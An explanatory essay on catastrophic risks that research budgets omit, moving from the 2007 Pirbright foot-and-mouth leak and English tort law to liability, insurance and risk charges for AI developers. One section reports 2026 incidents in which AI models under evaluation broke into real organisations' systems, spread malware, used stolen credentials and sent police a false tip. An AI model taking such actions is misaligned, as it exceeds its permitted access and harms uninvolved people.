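# Uninternalised catastrophic risk in dangerous research and technology development

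## Why the cost of a catastrophe is missing from the budget of those who risk it

Some research and technology development carries a small chance of harm far larger than the people doing it could pay for. If most of that harm would fall on outsiders, nobody budgets for it, and the risk is uninternalised. The problem arises in laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens, and writers on AI policy apply the same analysis to companies that develop advanced AI. Some writers would charge for the risk in advance, while others would rely on lawsuits, state-backed insurance, or bans and licences. Still others think that existing law and professional care are already enough.

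A 2007 accident in England was small compared with a catastrophe, but it shows much of the mechanism, and the record of who paid for it is unusually full.

### The Pirbright outbreak

On 3 August 2007 scientists at Pirbright, in Surrey, confirmed foot-and-mouth disease, a highly contagious infection of cattle, sheep and pigs, in animals from a farm a few kilometres away. Their own site soon came under suspicion. Spratt (2007), who led an official review of biosecurity there, reported that the strain was not believed to circulate in nature but that both of the site's main occupants had used it. These were the Institute for Animal Health, a government-funded research body, and Merial Animal Health, a private vaccine maker that rented its plot from the institute. Investigators concluded that the virus had most likely leaked from drainage pipes into the soil and left the site on vehicles. According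 to 4NI's *Foot-And-Mouth Report Blames Leaky Drains* (2007), the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, found "long-term damage" to the pipework and thought heavy rain and building work had probably contributed.

People on the site knew about the weakness. *Foot and Mouth Disease 2007* (Anderson, 2008), the official review of the outbreak, recounts that an unreliable heat-treatment plant for liquid waste went out of service in 2003, and that a chemical "stop-gap" was still in use four years later. The official who licensed the site for Defra, the environment and farming ministry, knew that Merial was producing large volumes of virus and that live virus was probably entering the drains, but he trusted the final chemical treatment to kill it. Nobody formally reported the risk to the ministry's senior managers.

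The virus reached eight farms. To contain it, the government stopped livestock movements across Great Britain and the European Union banned exports, so the costs extended well beyond the infected farms. Anderson gave Defra's estimates of £47 million for the ministry and £100 million for the livestock industry. The cost to the rest of the economy had not yet been worked out. The industry's losses came from lost sales, movement restrictions and extra feed, as FarmingUK reported in *CLA says Pirbright decision disrespects rural economy*. Farquhar, Cotton-Barratt and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Pricing Externalities to Balance Public Risks and Benefits of Research*, note that consumers also bore costs because food prices rose.

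The institute's entire budget at Pirbright for 2007–08 was £11.6 million, less than a tenth of that £147 million. The maximum fine for breaching the licence to hold the virus was £5,000. The outbreak could have been far worse. One in 2001, which had nothing to do with Pirbright, cost the country some £8 billion, nearly 700 times the laboratory's yearly budget. Anderson counted at least 14 escapes since 1960, from research institutions and vaccine plants, that had led to outbreaks.

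Nobody paid even the £5,000. Surrey County Council considered prosecuting the two operators for breaching their licences but gave up because it could not prove which was responsible, as Farmers Weekly reported in *No prosecutions over foot-and-mouth outbreak*. The council's trading standards manager, quoted in Country Life's *Foot & Mouth*, blamed the shared facilities. The two laboratories used the same drains, so a leak could have begun with either.

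Economists call the farmers' losses an externality, which is a cost or benefit of an activity that falls on people who have no part in deciding on it. Internalising the cost means making those who decide on the activity bear it, so that they take it into account. Beforehand, they should take into account the expected harm, which is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. If the chance of a leak like the one in 2007 had been one in fifty each year (an invented figure, since nobody had calculated a real one), the expected harm would have been about £3 million a year, a quarter of the laboratory's budget. The £5,000 fine gave nobody reason to spend anywhere near that much on pipes.

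One part of the story doesn't fit the definition well, because some of the cost fell on a body that had a say in the matter. Defra supplied 43% of the Pirbright laboratory's income, issued the licences, and then paid £47 million. This made little difference. The ministry's most senior official told Anderson that discussions between the regulator and the licence-holders would not have reached the management board. If a ministry pays for a disaster from one budget while the people in charge of another decide about the drains, the payment does nothing to internalise the risk.

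### What the farmers could recover

The ordinary way to move a loss back to whoever caused it is to sue. A person who causes harm is liable in negligence only if they failed to take reasonable care, whereas strict liability applies whether or not they took care. English law has long applied a form of strict liability to dangerous things that escape from someone's land, under the rule from the nineteenth-century case *Rylands v Fletcher*. Farmers who lost money in 2007 relied on negligence, on this rule, and on nuisance, which protects people's use of their land.

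They had a discouraging precedent from the same village. Cattle near Pirbright had caught foot-and-mouth disease in 1959–60, allegedly after a virus escaped from the research institute there, and the government closed the markets at Guildford and Farnham. A firm of cattle auctioneers, Weller & Co, sued for its lost profits. Bannister's *Foot & Mouth outbreak in Surrey 50 years ago set legal precedent*, a solicitor's account of the case, explains that the firm lost because the institute owed its duty of care to the owners of cattle that escaping virus might infect, and the auctioneers owned no cattle. In *Weller v Foot and Mouth Disease Research Institute* (1966), the judge worried about how far the auctioneers' argument would extend, since an escape was "a tragedy which can foreseeably affect almost all businesses in that area", from hauliers to dairymen and sellers of feed. The headnote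 in Lloyd's Law Reports' *Weller & Co. v. Foot and Mouth Disease Research Institute* (1965) records that the claim in strict liability failed as well, because the judge also confined the *Rylands* rule to proximate and direct consequences.

After the 2007 outbreak, fourteen livestock farmers sued the institute, Merial and Defra. Seven of them had lost animals to the cull. The institute and Merial paid those seven everything they had claimed, without admitting liability, according to the High Court of Justice's later ruling on costs, *D Pride & Partners v Institute for Animal Health & Ors* (2009). The two operators' solicitors had explained that neither would admit liability because each defendant believed that any liability lay with one of the others.

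The remaining seven were test claimants for a much larger group. Their animals had stayed healthy, but the restrictions had reduced their sales and milk production and increased their spending on feed. In March 2009 the judge dismissed their claims without a trial, holding that they would lose even if negligence had caused the leak. Most of their losses were pure economic loss, meaning financial loss that does not follow from physical damage to the claimant's person or property. English courts generally exclude such loss from the duty of care. Some of the damage was arguably physical, as when an animal that could not be moved grew too fat to fetch the best price. According to a summary by the institute's barristers, Old Square Chambers' *D Pride & Partners v. Institute for Animal Health* (2009), the judge excluded that damage too, because it resulted indirectly from government restrictions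 and not from the virus. He saw no principled way to let these farmers recover while refusing hauliers, slaughterhouses and auctioneers. He applied the same limits to nuisance and to the *Rylands* rule.

The farmers then had to pay towards their opponents' legal costs. The judge ordered interim payments of £820,000 in total.

Farquhar and colleagues write that prosecutors could not seek damages over Pirbright because no specific party was demonstrably negligent. This conflates a criminal prosecution with a civil case. Uncertainty about which operator was at fault stopped the prosecution, where only a small fine was at stake. In the civil case, the operators paid for the culled animals despite the same uncertainty. The other farmers lost on a point of law, and proof of fault would not have helped them.

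The High Court of Australia drew the line differently in *Perre v Apand Pty Ltd* (1999). A company had supplied diseased seed potatoes to a farm in South Australia. Western Australia barred potatoes grown within a certain distance of an infected farm, so growers two or three kilometres away lost that market even though their own crops were never infected. The court held that the company owed these growers a duty of care. The chief justice stressed that the company's internal communications showed it knew about the danger to growers within 20 kilometres. The growers were an identifiable and vulnerable group, and liability to them was unlikely to be unlimited.

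That reasoning would help fewer of Pirbright's victims than it may seem to. The 2007 restrictions affected every livestock farmer in Great Britain and the trades that depend on them. Both the English and the Australian judges were guarding against liability to an indefinite number of people, and that number becomes more indefinite as accidents get larger. If a human virus escaped, the owners of restaurants and airlines that had to stop trading would probably face this obstacle under English law, but people the virus killed or made ill probably would not, because bodily injury is the plainest kind of direct harm.

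### The judgment-proof problem

Even if the law awarded every victim full compensation, a court could collect only what the defendant has. A party is judgment-proof if it has too few assets to pay the damages a court could award. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), the economist Steven Shavell analysed how such a party behaves before any accident happens.

Let x be the amount a party spends on care. Let p(x) be the probability of an accident at that level of care, which falls as x rises, and let L be the size of the harm. The total cost to society is then

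x + p(x)L

and society wants the x that makes this sum smallest. A strictly liable party with assets A cannot lose more than A, however large the harm, so it minimises

x + p(x)min(L, A)

where min(L, A) is whichever of the two is smaller. If A is at least as large as L, the two expressions are identical and liability works as it should: the party chooses the care that society would have chosen for it. If A is smaller, the party acts as though the worst possible accident were one of size A.

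Society would keep paying for precautions until one more dollar reduced expected harm by only a dollar. The party creating the risk stops spending when one more dollar reduces its own expected liability by only a dollar. At that point, another dollar would still reduce the expected harm to everyone by L/A dollars, where L is the total harm a catastrophe would cause and A is the amount the party would have to pay for it.

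Suppose a laboratory has assets of $1 billion and a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of an accident that does $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $100 million a year, but the laboratory can lose no more than its assets, so its own expected liability is only $100,000 a year. A safety measure that costs $5 million a year and halves the chance of the accident would save society an expected $50 million a year and the laboratory $50,000. A laboratory that weighs only its own costs would not buy the measure unless its assets exceeded $100 billion.

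Switching to a negligence rule changes the numbers a little. If the courts regard the measure as part of reasonable care, a laboratory that buys it escapes liability and saves the full $100,000. That is still only a fiftieth of the measure's price, so the laboratory does better to skip it and accept a 1-in-10,000 chance of bankruptcy each year.

The example also shows that the importance of the obstacles at Pirbright depends on the size of the harm. The law on economic loss kept most of the £147 million from falling on the operators there. Ability to pay was probably not the obstacle, since Merial had yearly sales of over $2 billion. With a trillion-dollar harm, the laboratory's limited assets become the main obstacle. Courts could refuse to compensate 99.9% of the damage without changing the laboratory's incentives, because the remaining $1 billion would already take everything it owned.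 Allowing more people to sue would therefore achieve little unless there were also more money to pay them. Difficulty proving who caused the harm weakens the incentive at any scale. If victims have only an even chance of showing which laboratory caused the accident, the $100,000 incentive falls to $50,000.

Universities are an obvious case, according to *Beyond risk-benefit analysis* (Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and Snyder-Beattie, 2016), a paper on experiments that give pathogens new and dangerous properties. Many universities self-insure, which means they pay for accidents from their own funds. That is sensible for a burned hand or a small local infection, but a university may not have the assets to cover a catastrophe. The paper adds that, under a blanket policy of this kind, a university's financial planners may never look at the liability risk of particular projects, in which case even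 the $100,000 is left out of the calculation.

### Remorse, and the subsidy to risky work

Shavell's model describes a party that cares only about money, but scientists have other motives. A researcher who works with a dangerous virus is usually among the first people it would infect, and would be horrified to have started an epidemic. Fear and conscience might therefore make researchers careful where liability does not.

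Cotton-Barratt argues that feelings do not scale with the harm, according to a summary by 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that interviewed him for its podcast. Someone who would feel terrible about causing an accident that killed five people would feel worse about one that killed 500 million, but not 100 million times worse. Researchers' fear for their own lives is also limited, because their own death is the same loss to them however many others die.

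In the model, remorse adds an amount R to what the party stands to lose, so the party minimises x + p(x)(min(L, A) + R). This raises the level of care. But R stays roughly constant while L can grow almost without limit, so remorse closes the gap for small accidents and barely narrows it for the largest. In the worked example, the laboratory's leaders would buy the $5 million measure only if they dreaded the accident as much as a further loss of $99 billion.

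Cotton-Barratt and colleagues expect that the personal consequences of a major accident would deter scientists from reckless behaviour even if an insurer paid the bill. This is consistent with the argument about scale. Avoiding recklessness takes little money, and a decent person does it without a cost-benefit calculation. The measures left out are expensive ones, such as a second treatment plant or a slower method, that only such a calculation would justify.

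Unpaid risk affects which work gets done, as well as how carefully it is done. Farquhar and colleagues point out that grant reviewers weigh a project's promise mainly against its direct financial cost. Suppose two proposals each ask for $1 million, and reviewers find the first slightly more promising. Its experiments carry a one-in-a-million chance of an accident that would do $1 trillion of harm, while the second proposal carries no such risk. The expected harm of the first is therefore $1 million, which brings its full cost to $2 million. A panel that compares only the amounts requested will still choose it, although it costs twice as much as the second for a slightly better result.

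Cotton-Barratt and colleagues describe this as an implicit public subsidy that favours risky research over safe research. No one votes for it, and no account shows its size until something goes wrong. Farquhar and colleagues observe that the money then comes largely from disaster-response agencies, which have little influence over the risks that funders and laboratories take. Defenders of the present system stress that whether the subsidy is a mistake in a particular case depends partly on what outsiders gain from the research. However, it still distorts the choice between two equally promising projects, because the safer one gets no credit for being safe.

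Pirbright's pricing shows how a subsidy like this persists even under careful accounting. A few years before the outbreak, a government study warned that British research institutes were recovering too little of their costs. The institute then moved its contracts to "full economic cost", which covers the research itself and the upkeep of the laboratories. Defra received no extra money to meet the higher prices, so it could pay for fewer projects. The new price still covered only the institute's own costs and left out losses to others, such as those of a farmer in Wales who could not sell his lambs because of an outbreak traced to a drain in Surrey.

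## How the same reasoning applies to advanced AI development

A frontier AI developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, faces much the same choice as the laboratory in Shavell's model. It can test a new AI model for longer or guard it better, but either takes money or time. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil argues that the core problem of AI policy is an externality of the same kind. His example is the risk that a model helps terrorists build a biological weapon.

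### Who gains and who could lose

A more capable model brings the developer revenue, raises the value of shares held by its investors and staff, and gives customers a product they will pay for. Some people who pay nothing also benefit, such as patients whose doctors learn of a new treatment. The harm may fall on quite different people. A model may be misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its makers did not intend, or it may go beyond its instructions. Either way, it can harm anyone whose computers, money or health it can affect.

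Shareholders can lose only the value of their shares, because company law protects their other property. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, imagines an AI system that kills a million people. The developer would be judgment-proof, because the damages would bankrupt it and exceed any plausible insurance policy.

American agencies usually value the prevention of one expected death at about $10 million, a figure known as the value of a statistical life, according to the economist Charles Jones in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). At that rate, Weil's million deaths are a loss of $10 trillion. Suppose the developer is worth $500 billion, and a month of extra testing would cost it $2 billion in sales and lower the chance of the disaster by 1 in 1,000. The delay would save society an expected $10 billion but save shareholders only $500 million, so shareholders who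 cared only about money would oppose it even though society would benefit overall.

In this invented example, the company stands to lose a twentieth of the harm it could cause, whereas the laboratory in the earlier example stood to lose only a thousandth. The company would have reason to take full care to avoid an accident that cost $100 billion, which is true of few universities. However, much of a technology company's market value comes from profits that investors expect in future. Fear of losing that value can make shareholders careful, but victims could never collect it, because a bankrupt developer's assets would sell for far less. A developer may therefore have a fairly strong incentive to avoid an accident but be unable to compensate the victims if one happens.

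Weil argues that outsiders' share in the benefits of AI doesn't justify making them carry some of the risk, because governments can reward useful work directly, with grants, tax credits or prizes. Letting developers ignore the harm they risk also subsidises that work, but the subsidy is poorly targeted.

### Harm before release

Once a model is on sale, the market internalises some of the harm it causes, because customers who suffer from a bad model can stop paying for it. A bystander injured by a customer's AI system can at least seek compensation from both the customer and the developer, although Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that American courts have few precedents for deciding which of them should pay.

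A model may have no customers during research. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) stress in *Catastrophic Liability* that the danger begins in development, when a model could escape its makers' control or thieves could steal it. They add that companies may use their most advanced models internally for long periods to speed up their own research. Those models could have wider permissions than the public versions, and regulators would not see them.

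Events in 2026 showed this on a small scale. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during what its chief executive called an "evaluation of our models", as Fatimah reported in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (2026). Anthropic then searched the records of 141,006 of its own test runs and found that its models had entered the real systems of three organisations, as described in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The tests asked a model to break into the computers of a fictional target, and the instructions said that it had no internet access. The model did have access, because Anthropic and the contractor that supplied the test environment had misunderstood each other.

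One of the models published malicious software on a public site, where 15 real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour. One belonged to a security company that had nothing to do with the test, and the model used credentials stolen from the company to get further into its network. Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations by the time it published its account, and neither had noticed anything.

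In August, Anthropic found a fourth break-in, dating from January, in a batch of records that the first search had missed, according to SecurityWeek. In October the company told the State Department that a model under test had submitted 20 visa applications through a public web form, and police in Philadelphia said that an Anthropic model had sent them a false tip about a homicide. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, report that officials had processed none of the visa applications. A White House task force told Anthropic to help everyone affected, but did not say what would happen to a company that refused.

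The July incidents caused little known damage, and they probably did not result from an attempt to save money. Anthropic says that checking the internet connections beforehand and monitoring the tests as they ran could have prevented them, and neither is expensive for a company of its size. But the affected organisations had no part in the tests and no say in how carefully anyone ran them. A victim also cannot sue over a break-in it never notices, so without Anthropic's own search, these organisations would probably have borne the damage themselves.

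### Developers would die too

An AI catastrophe that killed everyone would kill the developers' executives and their children. Some people conclude that executives already have enough incentive to prevent the catastrophe that matters most, since no fine could frighten them more.

The reply from AI Impacts, in *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks*, is that anyone who puts humanity at risk for private gain will take more risk than is best for society. Let p be the probability that a project kills everyone. Let V be the value, in money, that an executive places on surviving along with their family, and let G be what the executive stands to gain by going ahead. Self-interest favours the project whenever

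G > pV

or, put differently, whenever the risk is below G/V. For humanity the loss is not V but L, the value of everyone's life together. If the executive's gain were the only benefit, the highest risk worth taking would be G/L.

Suppose the executive expects to gain $1 billion and values their own survival at $10 billion, a thousand times the official American figure of $10 million for one life. Any risk below 10% is then worth taking for them. If each of eight billion lives is valued at $10 million, the total loss L is $80 quadrillion, and a gain of $1 billion justifies a risk of at most 1 in 80 million. The American figure is surely too high for the whole world, but dividing it by a hundred raises the limit only to 1 in 800,000. If the executive valued survival at the same $10 million as everyone else, they would bear one eight-billionth of the total loss.

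Fear of death rules out some projects, since hardly anyone would continue working on a model they expected to kill them, whatever the pay. It does not rule out projects whose risk is small enough for an ambitious person to accept but far too large for everyone else. It is also a weak safeguard against catastrophes that most people survive. If an AI system killed a million people at random, an executive's chance of being among them would be about 1 in 8,000.

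The incentive weakens further if people doubt that their own choice matters. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, describes an engineer who thinks AI will probably kill everyone, but that quitting would barely change the odds because another company would carry on. Meanwhile, staying pays a very large salary. The essay warns that such explanations oversimplify human psychology and may hold only "a grain of truth". In the example above, suppose a rival would take over, so that the executive's withdrawal would cut the risk only from 10% to 9.9%. Going ahead would then cost the executive an expected $10 million, a hundredth of the gain.

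Customers are in a similar position. AI Impacts imagines someone choosing between an AI lawyer for $100 and a human one for $10,000. This person believes that relying on AI systems is gradually taking power away from humanity, and cares about this. But one purchase makes almost no difference, so the person won't pay an extra $9,900 for the human lawyer.

A society acting for everyone might still accept some risk. Jones cites his earlier paper, which found that people might rationally accept quite a large chance of catastrophe if AI also lowered death rates. Executives and the public could therefore agree that a model is worth building. They would still disagree about how much to spend on making it safe, because the developer pays for the precautions and nearly all of the protection goes to others.

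### How much a society would spend

Jones estimates what that spending should be if AI development goes ahead. He begins with Covid-19, which posed a mortality risk of about 0.3% and led Americans to give up nearly 4% of a year's GDP by cutting back on economic activity. He then values a statistical life at $10 million, which makes avoiding a 1% risk of death worth $100,000 per person, more than the annual GDP per person of about $85,000.

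Whether the money is well spent depends on how much risk it removes. In Jones's model a typical person divides income between consumption and safety for ten years, and then faces a single chance of extinction. If x is spending on safety, that chance is

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

where δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the share of it that money could ever remove, and α sets how quickly spending works. Jones's main case puts δ₀ at 1% and φ at one half. He sets α so that a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk. Future generations count for nothing.

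On these assumptions, optimal spending is 15.8% of GDP a year for the decade, or about $13,000 a year per American. That would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Optimal spending falls to 8.3% of GDP if either the initial risk or the value of a life is halved, and to 5.9% if money could remove only a fifth of the risk. It rises to 29.5% if weight is also given to one future generation as large as the present population.

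The optimal amount to spend on safety can also be zero. By Jones's approximation, the first dollar spent in the main case, where the initial risk is 1%, buys about three dollars' worth of safety. If the initial risk were 0.1%, it would buy only 30 cents' worth, so it would be best to spend nothing. To allow for uncertainty, he ran the model 10 million times with randomly drawn values, including an initial risk between zero and 2%. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was zero in 33% of the runs and at least 1% of GDP in 65%.

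The results are only as reliable as the assumptions behind them. Jones's 1% existential risk is low compared with the survey he cites, in which the median AI researcher put it at 5% or 10% depending on the question. The assumed effectiveness of spending is probably less reliable, because no country has ever spent a large part of its income on AI safety. But the conclusion doesn't depend on special concern for the distant future. Shulman and Thornley make the same point about catastrophes in general in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, where they argue that standard cost-benefit analysis already implies that governments should spend much more on preventing them.

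Jones's figures are for a society that makes decisions collectively. A single American who paid for that first dollar of safety would share the three-dollar return with some 340 million others and receive about a millionth of a cent. Jones writes that the actions of AI companies have "huge externalities", and he ends by asking whether governments should tax GPUs, the chips used to train AI models, and spend the revenue on safety research.

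### How far the comparison with laboratories holds

A pathogen laboratory and an AI developer both take a small chance of causing harm that could exceed the value of everything they own, and that harm can reach strangers before the work has produced anything useful. Their failures have also been similar. The official who licensed Pirbright assumed the last chemical treatment would kill any virus in the drains, and Anthropic assumed its test environment had no internet access.

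The plainest difference is money. The institute at Pirbright had a small budget, much of it from a ministry, while frontier developers sell products and raise capital from investors. A developer that had to pay for its risks could pass part of the cost to customers through higher prices, which a laboratory on a fixed grant cannot easily do. But a developer also has more to lose by being cautious. A scientist who waits six months for a better filter may lose a publication, while a developer that waits may lose billions in sales and perhaps its lead over a rival. The most advanced developers are also few and rich, so a government would find them more easily than it would find every laboratory that handles dangerous microbes, and could collect more from each.

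It is harder to find out what frontier AI developers do than what biological laboratories do. Academic biologists generally publish their methods, and a ministry at least licensed the work at Pirbright. Kierans and colleagues describe the practices of frontier developers as "often highly opaque". In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan (2026) observes that society depends heavily on the developers themselves to discover and understand the risks.

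The accident record for AI is correspondingly thin. Each escape of foot-and-mouth virus that Anderson counted had led to an outbreak that vets could date and map. Nearly all the known cases of AI models breaking into strangers' systems during tests come from 2026, and most were found by companies searching their own files. Many more may emerge, since Mills reported in *Scoop* (2026) that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were looking into tens of thousands of security incidents by September. But even a long list of minor incidents would be little help in estimating the chance of a disaster, which nobody has yet observed.

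It may also be hard to trace an AI harm to one place and moment. A virus has to leave a building, and its strain can point investigators to the site, whereas a model can run in thousands of places at once and customers can alter how it behaves. In an example from Weil, one company publishes its model, rivals learn from it and catch up, and the leading developer responds by rushing out a system that does harm. The first company added to the risk, but nobody could plausibly sue it.

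On the whole, however, Weil expects AI harms to be easier to trace than those of climate change, where no one can link a particular flood to a particular emitter. The July incidents support his view. Anthropic could trace its models' actions step by step because the test runs had left a written record, whereas at Pirbright nobody could prove which operator was responsible. But Anthropic, the company that had caused the harm, held the only complete copy of that record.

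## The case for charging each research project for its risk

The most direct way to correct a budget that omits a cost is to add the cost before the work begins. Owen Cotton-Barratt, Sebastian Farquhar and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, researchers in Oxford, worked out a plan for doing this with dangerous pathogen research. The plan began in 2014 as *Requiring liability insurance for dual-use research with potentially catastrophic consequences*, a short note from a policy group called the Global Priorities Project. They developed it further in a 2016 working paper and a 2017 article.

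Under the plan, someone independent estimates the harm that a project can be expected to do, and the estimate appears in the grant proposal as a cost. If c is the sum the laboratory asks for, p the chance of a catastrophic accident and L the harm it would do, reviewers weigh the project's scientific merit against

c + pL

instead of against c alone. The risky $1 million proposal in the earlier example, with its one-in-a-million chance of a trillion-dollar accident, would now carry a price of $2 million. A panel can still fund it, but only if the science seems worth twice the price of a safe project. The scientists also gain a reason to look for safer methods. If one costs an extra $200,000 and halves the chance of an accident, the full price falls to $1.7 million.

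### Why the plan leaves the benefits alone

The plan came out of a dispute over gain-of-function research, experiments that give an organism new or stronger properties. In 2012 scientists published experiments that had produced strains of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between mammals. H5N1 often kills the people it infects. Supporters said the work would improve surveillance and vaccines, while opponents feared that an accident could start a pandemic. The US government stopped funding such work on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses, and commissioned a consultancy, Gryphon Scientific, to weigh the risks against the benefits. Gryphon quantified the risk of accidents but could describe the benefits only qualitatively.

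Farquhar and colleagues think this will usually happen. A laboratory accident has to pass through a series of steps to become a pandemic, and analysts can estimate the probability of each from accident records and models of how diseases spread. These estimates are very uncertain because records are incomplete, new laboratories have no history, and nobody can test whether an altered virus would spread widely among people. But the analysts at least know which events they are estimating, whereas nobody can list in advance the discoveries that might bring benefits. That unpredictability is one reason for doing research. When scientists reconstructed the 1918 influenza virus, critics complained that the promised benefits were vague. The scientists later argued that the work had helped in managing the 2009 flu pandemic.

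Grant reviewers already choose between projects with uncertain benefits, so under the plan they keep that job. Specialists estimate the danger, because few scientists or grant-makers are trained in risk assessment. The public has a say in what the harm should cost, through legislators and courts or an accountable agency. Farquhar and colleagues prefer even a very uncertain figure to none. A panel that funds a risky project has implicitly judged the risk acceptable, and others can challenge a number more easily than an unstated judgement.

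Under the plan, the grant panel still has to weigh risk against benefit, but in a more familiar form, with the risk counted as part of a project's cost. Reviewers are used to ranking proposals by scientific promise, and may be much less sure whether a slightly better chance of a vaccine is worth another million dollars. Still, they face a similar choice whenever one expensive project competes with two cheap ones.

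Laboratories cannot charge the public for the benefits of their research, but the 2014 note argues that public funding exists to reward those benefits. Weil makes a similar argument about AI.

### Letting an insurer set the price

Two ways of arriving at the figure have been proposed. One is liability insurance. Legislators would declare the research an "inherently dangerous activity", which would make laboratories strictly liable for accidents. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues think courts in many common-law countries might apply that standard anyway, but a statute would settle the matter beforehand. The statute would also have to specify which losses count. Farquhar and colleagues suggest including damage to health and perhaps excluding lost tourism, which is close to the distinction the English courts made after Pirbright. Under the 2014 note's proposal, a laboratory would be liable only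 for simple, direct consequences, such as the accidental or deliberate release of a virus it had made.

The law would then require each laboratory to buy liability insurance, because a university may not have enough money to pay the damages itself. An insurer that expects to pay the claims has reason to examine the work and set the premium according to its risk. It might insist that the experiments take place at biosafety level 4, the highest level of containment, or that scientists make the virus less able to infect people. The laboratory would include the premium in its grant application.

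A bad pandemic could kill hundreds of millions of people, and paying the damages would bankrupt even the largest reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers. The proposal therefore allows a liability cap, a legal limit on total damages, which the 2014 note put at "perhaps in the billions of dollars".

The cap has a large effect on the price. If it were $10 billion, the insurer's expected payout on the one-in-a-million accident would be $10,000. A premium based on that payout would raise the cost of the $1 million project by 1%, whereas one based on the full expected harm would double it. For accidents on the scale of Pirbright, which would fall well below the cap, the premium could reflect the whole loss. But Cotton-Barratt and colleagues themselves write that, in experiments that could cause a pandemic, most of the risk lies in the small chance of catastrophe. Farquhar and colleagues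 accept that insurance would not fully internalise the catastrophic risk, and say that regulators would be essential for managing it.

### Letting a public body set the price

The alternative is for the state to set the charge. A public body would commission a study like Gryphon's, but limited to risks, and convert the expected deaths into money at the official value of a statistical life. Suppose the estimated chance that a type of experiment would kill 10 million people was 1 in 100 million a year. The expected loss would be a tenth of a life a year, so at $10 million a life, each laboratory doing the work would pay $1 million a year.

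Cotton-Barratt and colleagues would send the money to the agencies that would have to deal with a catastrophe, such as those for public health and disaster management, and use some of it to pay for the assessments. They leave open who should do the assessments and whether one country should keep the money when the risk is global.

A state charge avoids the judgment-proof problem in a way insurance cannot. The laboratory pays for the expected harm in advance, while it can afford to, so nobody needs assets as large as the catastrophe and the charge needs no cap. The charge would do much less for victims. A million dollars a year would cover very little of the compensation for the families of 10 million victims, so nearly all of it would have to come from general taxation.

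The authors hoped that other fields with a small chance of a very large accident could use the same method. Frontier AI developers do not apply to grant panels, so a charge on their work would come out of their own profits, like the tax on AI chips that Jones considered.

### Which price would be more accurate

An insurer loses its own money on accidents if it charges too little, and loses customers to competitors if it charges too much. The company that wins a contract by offering the lowest premium is often the one that has most underestimated the risk. Insurers know about this problem, called the winner's curse, and Farquhar and colleagues expect that knowledge to stop premiums from falling too low.

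Officials who set a charge have no money of their own at stake. Universities might press them for a low figure and opponents of the research for a high one, and the estimates rely on judgement enough that such pressure could change them. The 2014 note passed over government assessment partly for this reason. By 2016 the authors presented it as a serious alternative but declined to choose between the two.

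The insurer's advantage is probably smaller for catastrophes than for ordinary accidents. A company that underprices car insurance finds out within a year or two, but one that underprices a once-in-a-thousand-years accident will most likely collect premiums for decades and regard them as profit. Its shareholders still have money at risk, but the company will rarely see claims that would lead it to correct its estimate.

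Insurance would not remove politics either. A reader of the 2014 note worried that politicians could use the scheme to crush unpopular research by calling it dangerous. The reply was that a laboratory doing safe work should be able to find cheap insurance. The reader agreed, but said the political system might still hold researchers responsible for invented harms.

Deliberate misuse is the strongest reason to prefer a state charge. If terrorists made a weapon with the help of a published paper, a court would have to decide how far its authors were responsible, and the dispute could last for years. Unclear liability might also deter scientists from harmless work. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues mention "market share" liability, in which a court divides the damages among everyone who might have contributed, but they do not develop it. A charge paid in advance avoids the problem, because nobody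 has to trace the attack to a particular laboratory.

Gryphon concluded that misuse posed at least as large a risk as accidents. If so, a scheme that priced only accidents would miss at least half the risk. But misuse is harder to estimate because it depends on the intentions and skills of unknown people. The state charge therefore covers more of the risk only by relying on the least certain estimates, which come from a body with no financial reason to get them right.

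A state can also impose a charge without persuading anyone to sell insurance. According to Farquhar and colleagues, this kind of cover had no functioning market in 2017. The potential losses were too large, and with few customers an insurer might spend more on modelling the risk than it could hope to earn. American insurers had avoided nuclear power for the same reasons until Congress passed a special liability law in 1957. Farquhar and colleagues would deal with the first problem through the cap and the second by subsidising the models if necessary. They point out that insurers already model terrorism and pandemics, but also that a healthy market proved hard to maintain when governments tried compulsory insurance for environmental damage.

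The policy scholar Roger Pielke Jr. asked a couple of reinsurance executives in London whether gain-of-function research was insurable. They said it was, up to the point where a loss would threaten the insurers' survival. In *How to Regulate Gain-of-Function Research*, he compares an estimate of $16 trillion for the economic cost of Covid-19 with the $638 billion of capital held by all reinsurers in 2022. He proposes making private insurance a condition of doing the research and treating an insurer's refusal as a strong signal that the work is too dangerous to allow. But a refusal would be hard to interpret, since an insurer might also refuse because pricing a policy for a handful of laboratories isn't worth the trouble.

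### What a charge would do to laboratories

A charge paid out of existing budgets would leave less money for research. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend that governments increase funding for the life sciences to compensate. Governments already pay for any disasters that research causes, so the extra funding would move spending from crisis management to prevention.

The incentive to choose safer projects remains only if the extra money goes into the panel's general budget. Suppose a panel has $10 million and ten projects that cost $1 million each, and three of them now carry a charge of $1 million. Funding all ten would cost $13 million, so the government gives the panel another $3 million. The panel can fund the same ten projects, or it can replace the three risky ones with six safe ones. If the government instead reimbursed each charge as it arose, risky work would again cost the panel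 nothing extra. The government might also never provide the compensation, as Defra received none when the Pirbright institute raised its prices.

Accident reporting is a more awkward problem, because managers would have reason to keep quiet if a report raised their laboratory's premium. Other laboratories learn from reports of accidents and near misses, and a fast report can help contain an outbreak. Farquhar and colleagues suggest forbidding insurers to raise premiums after a report, or having public assessors disregard recent accidents.

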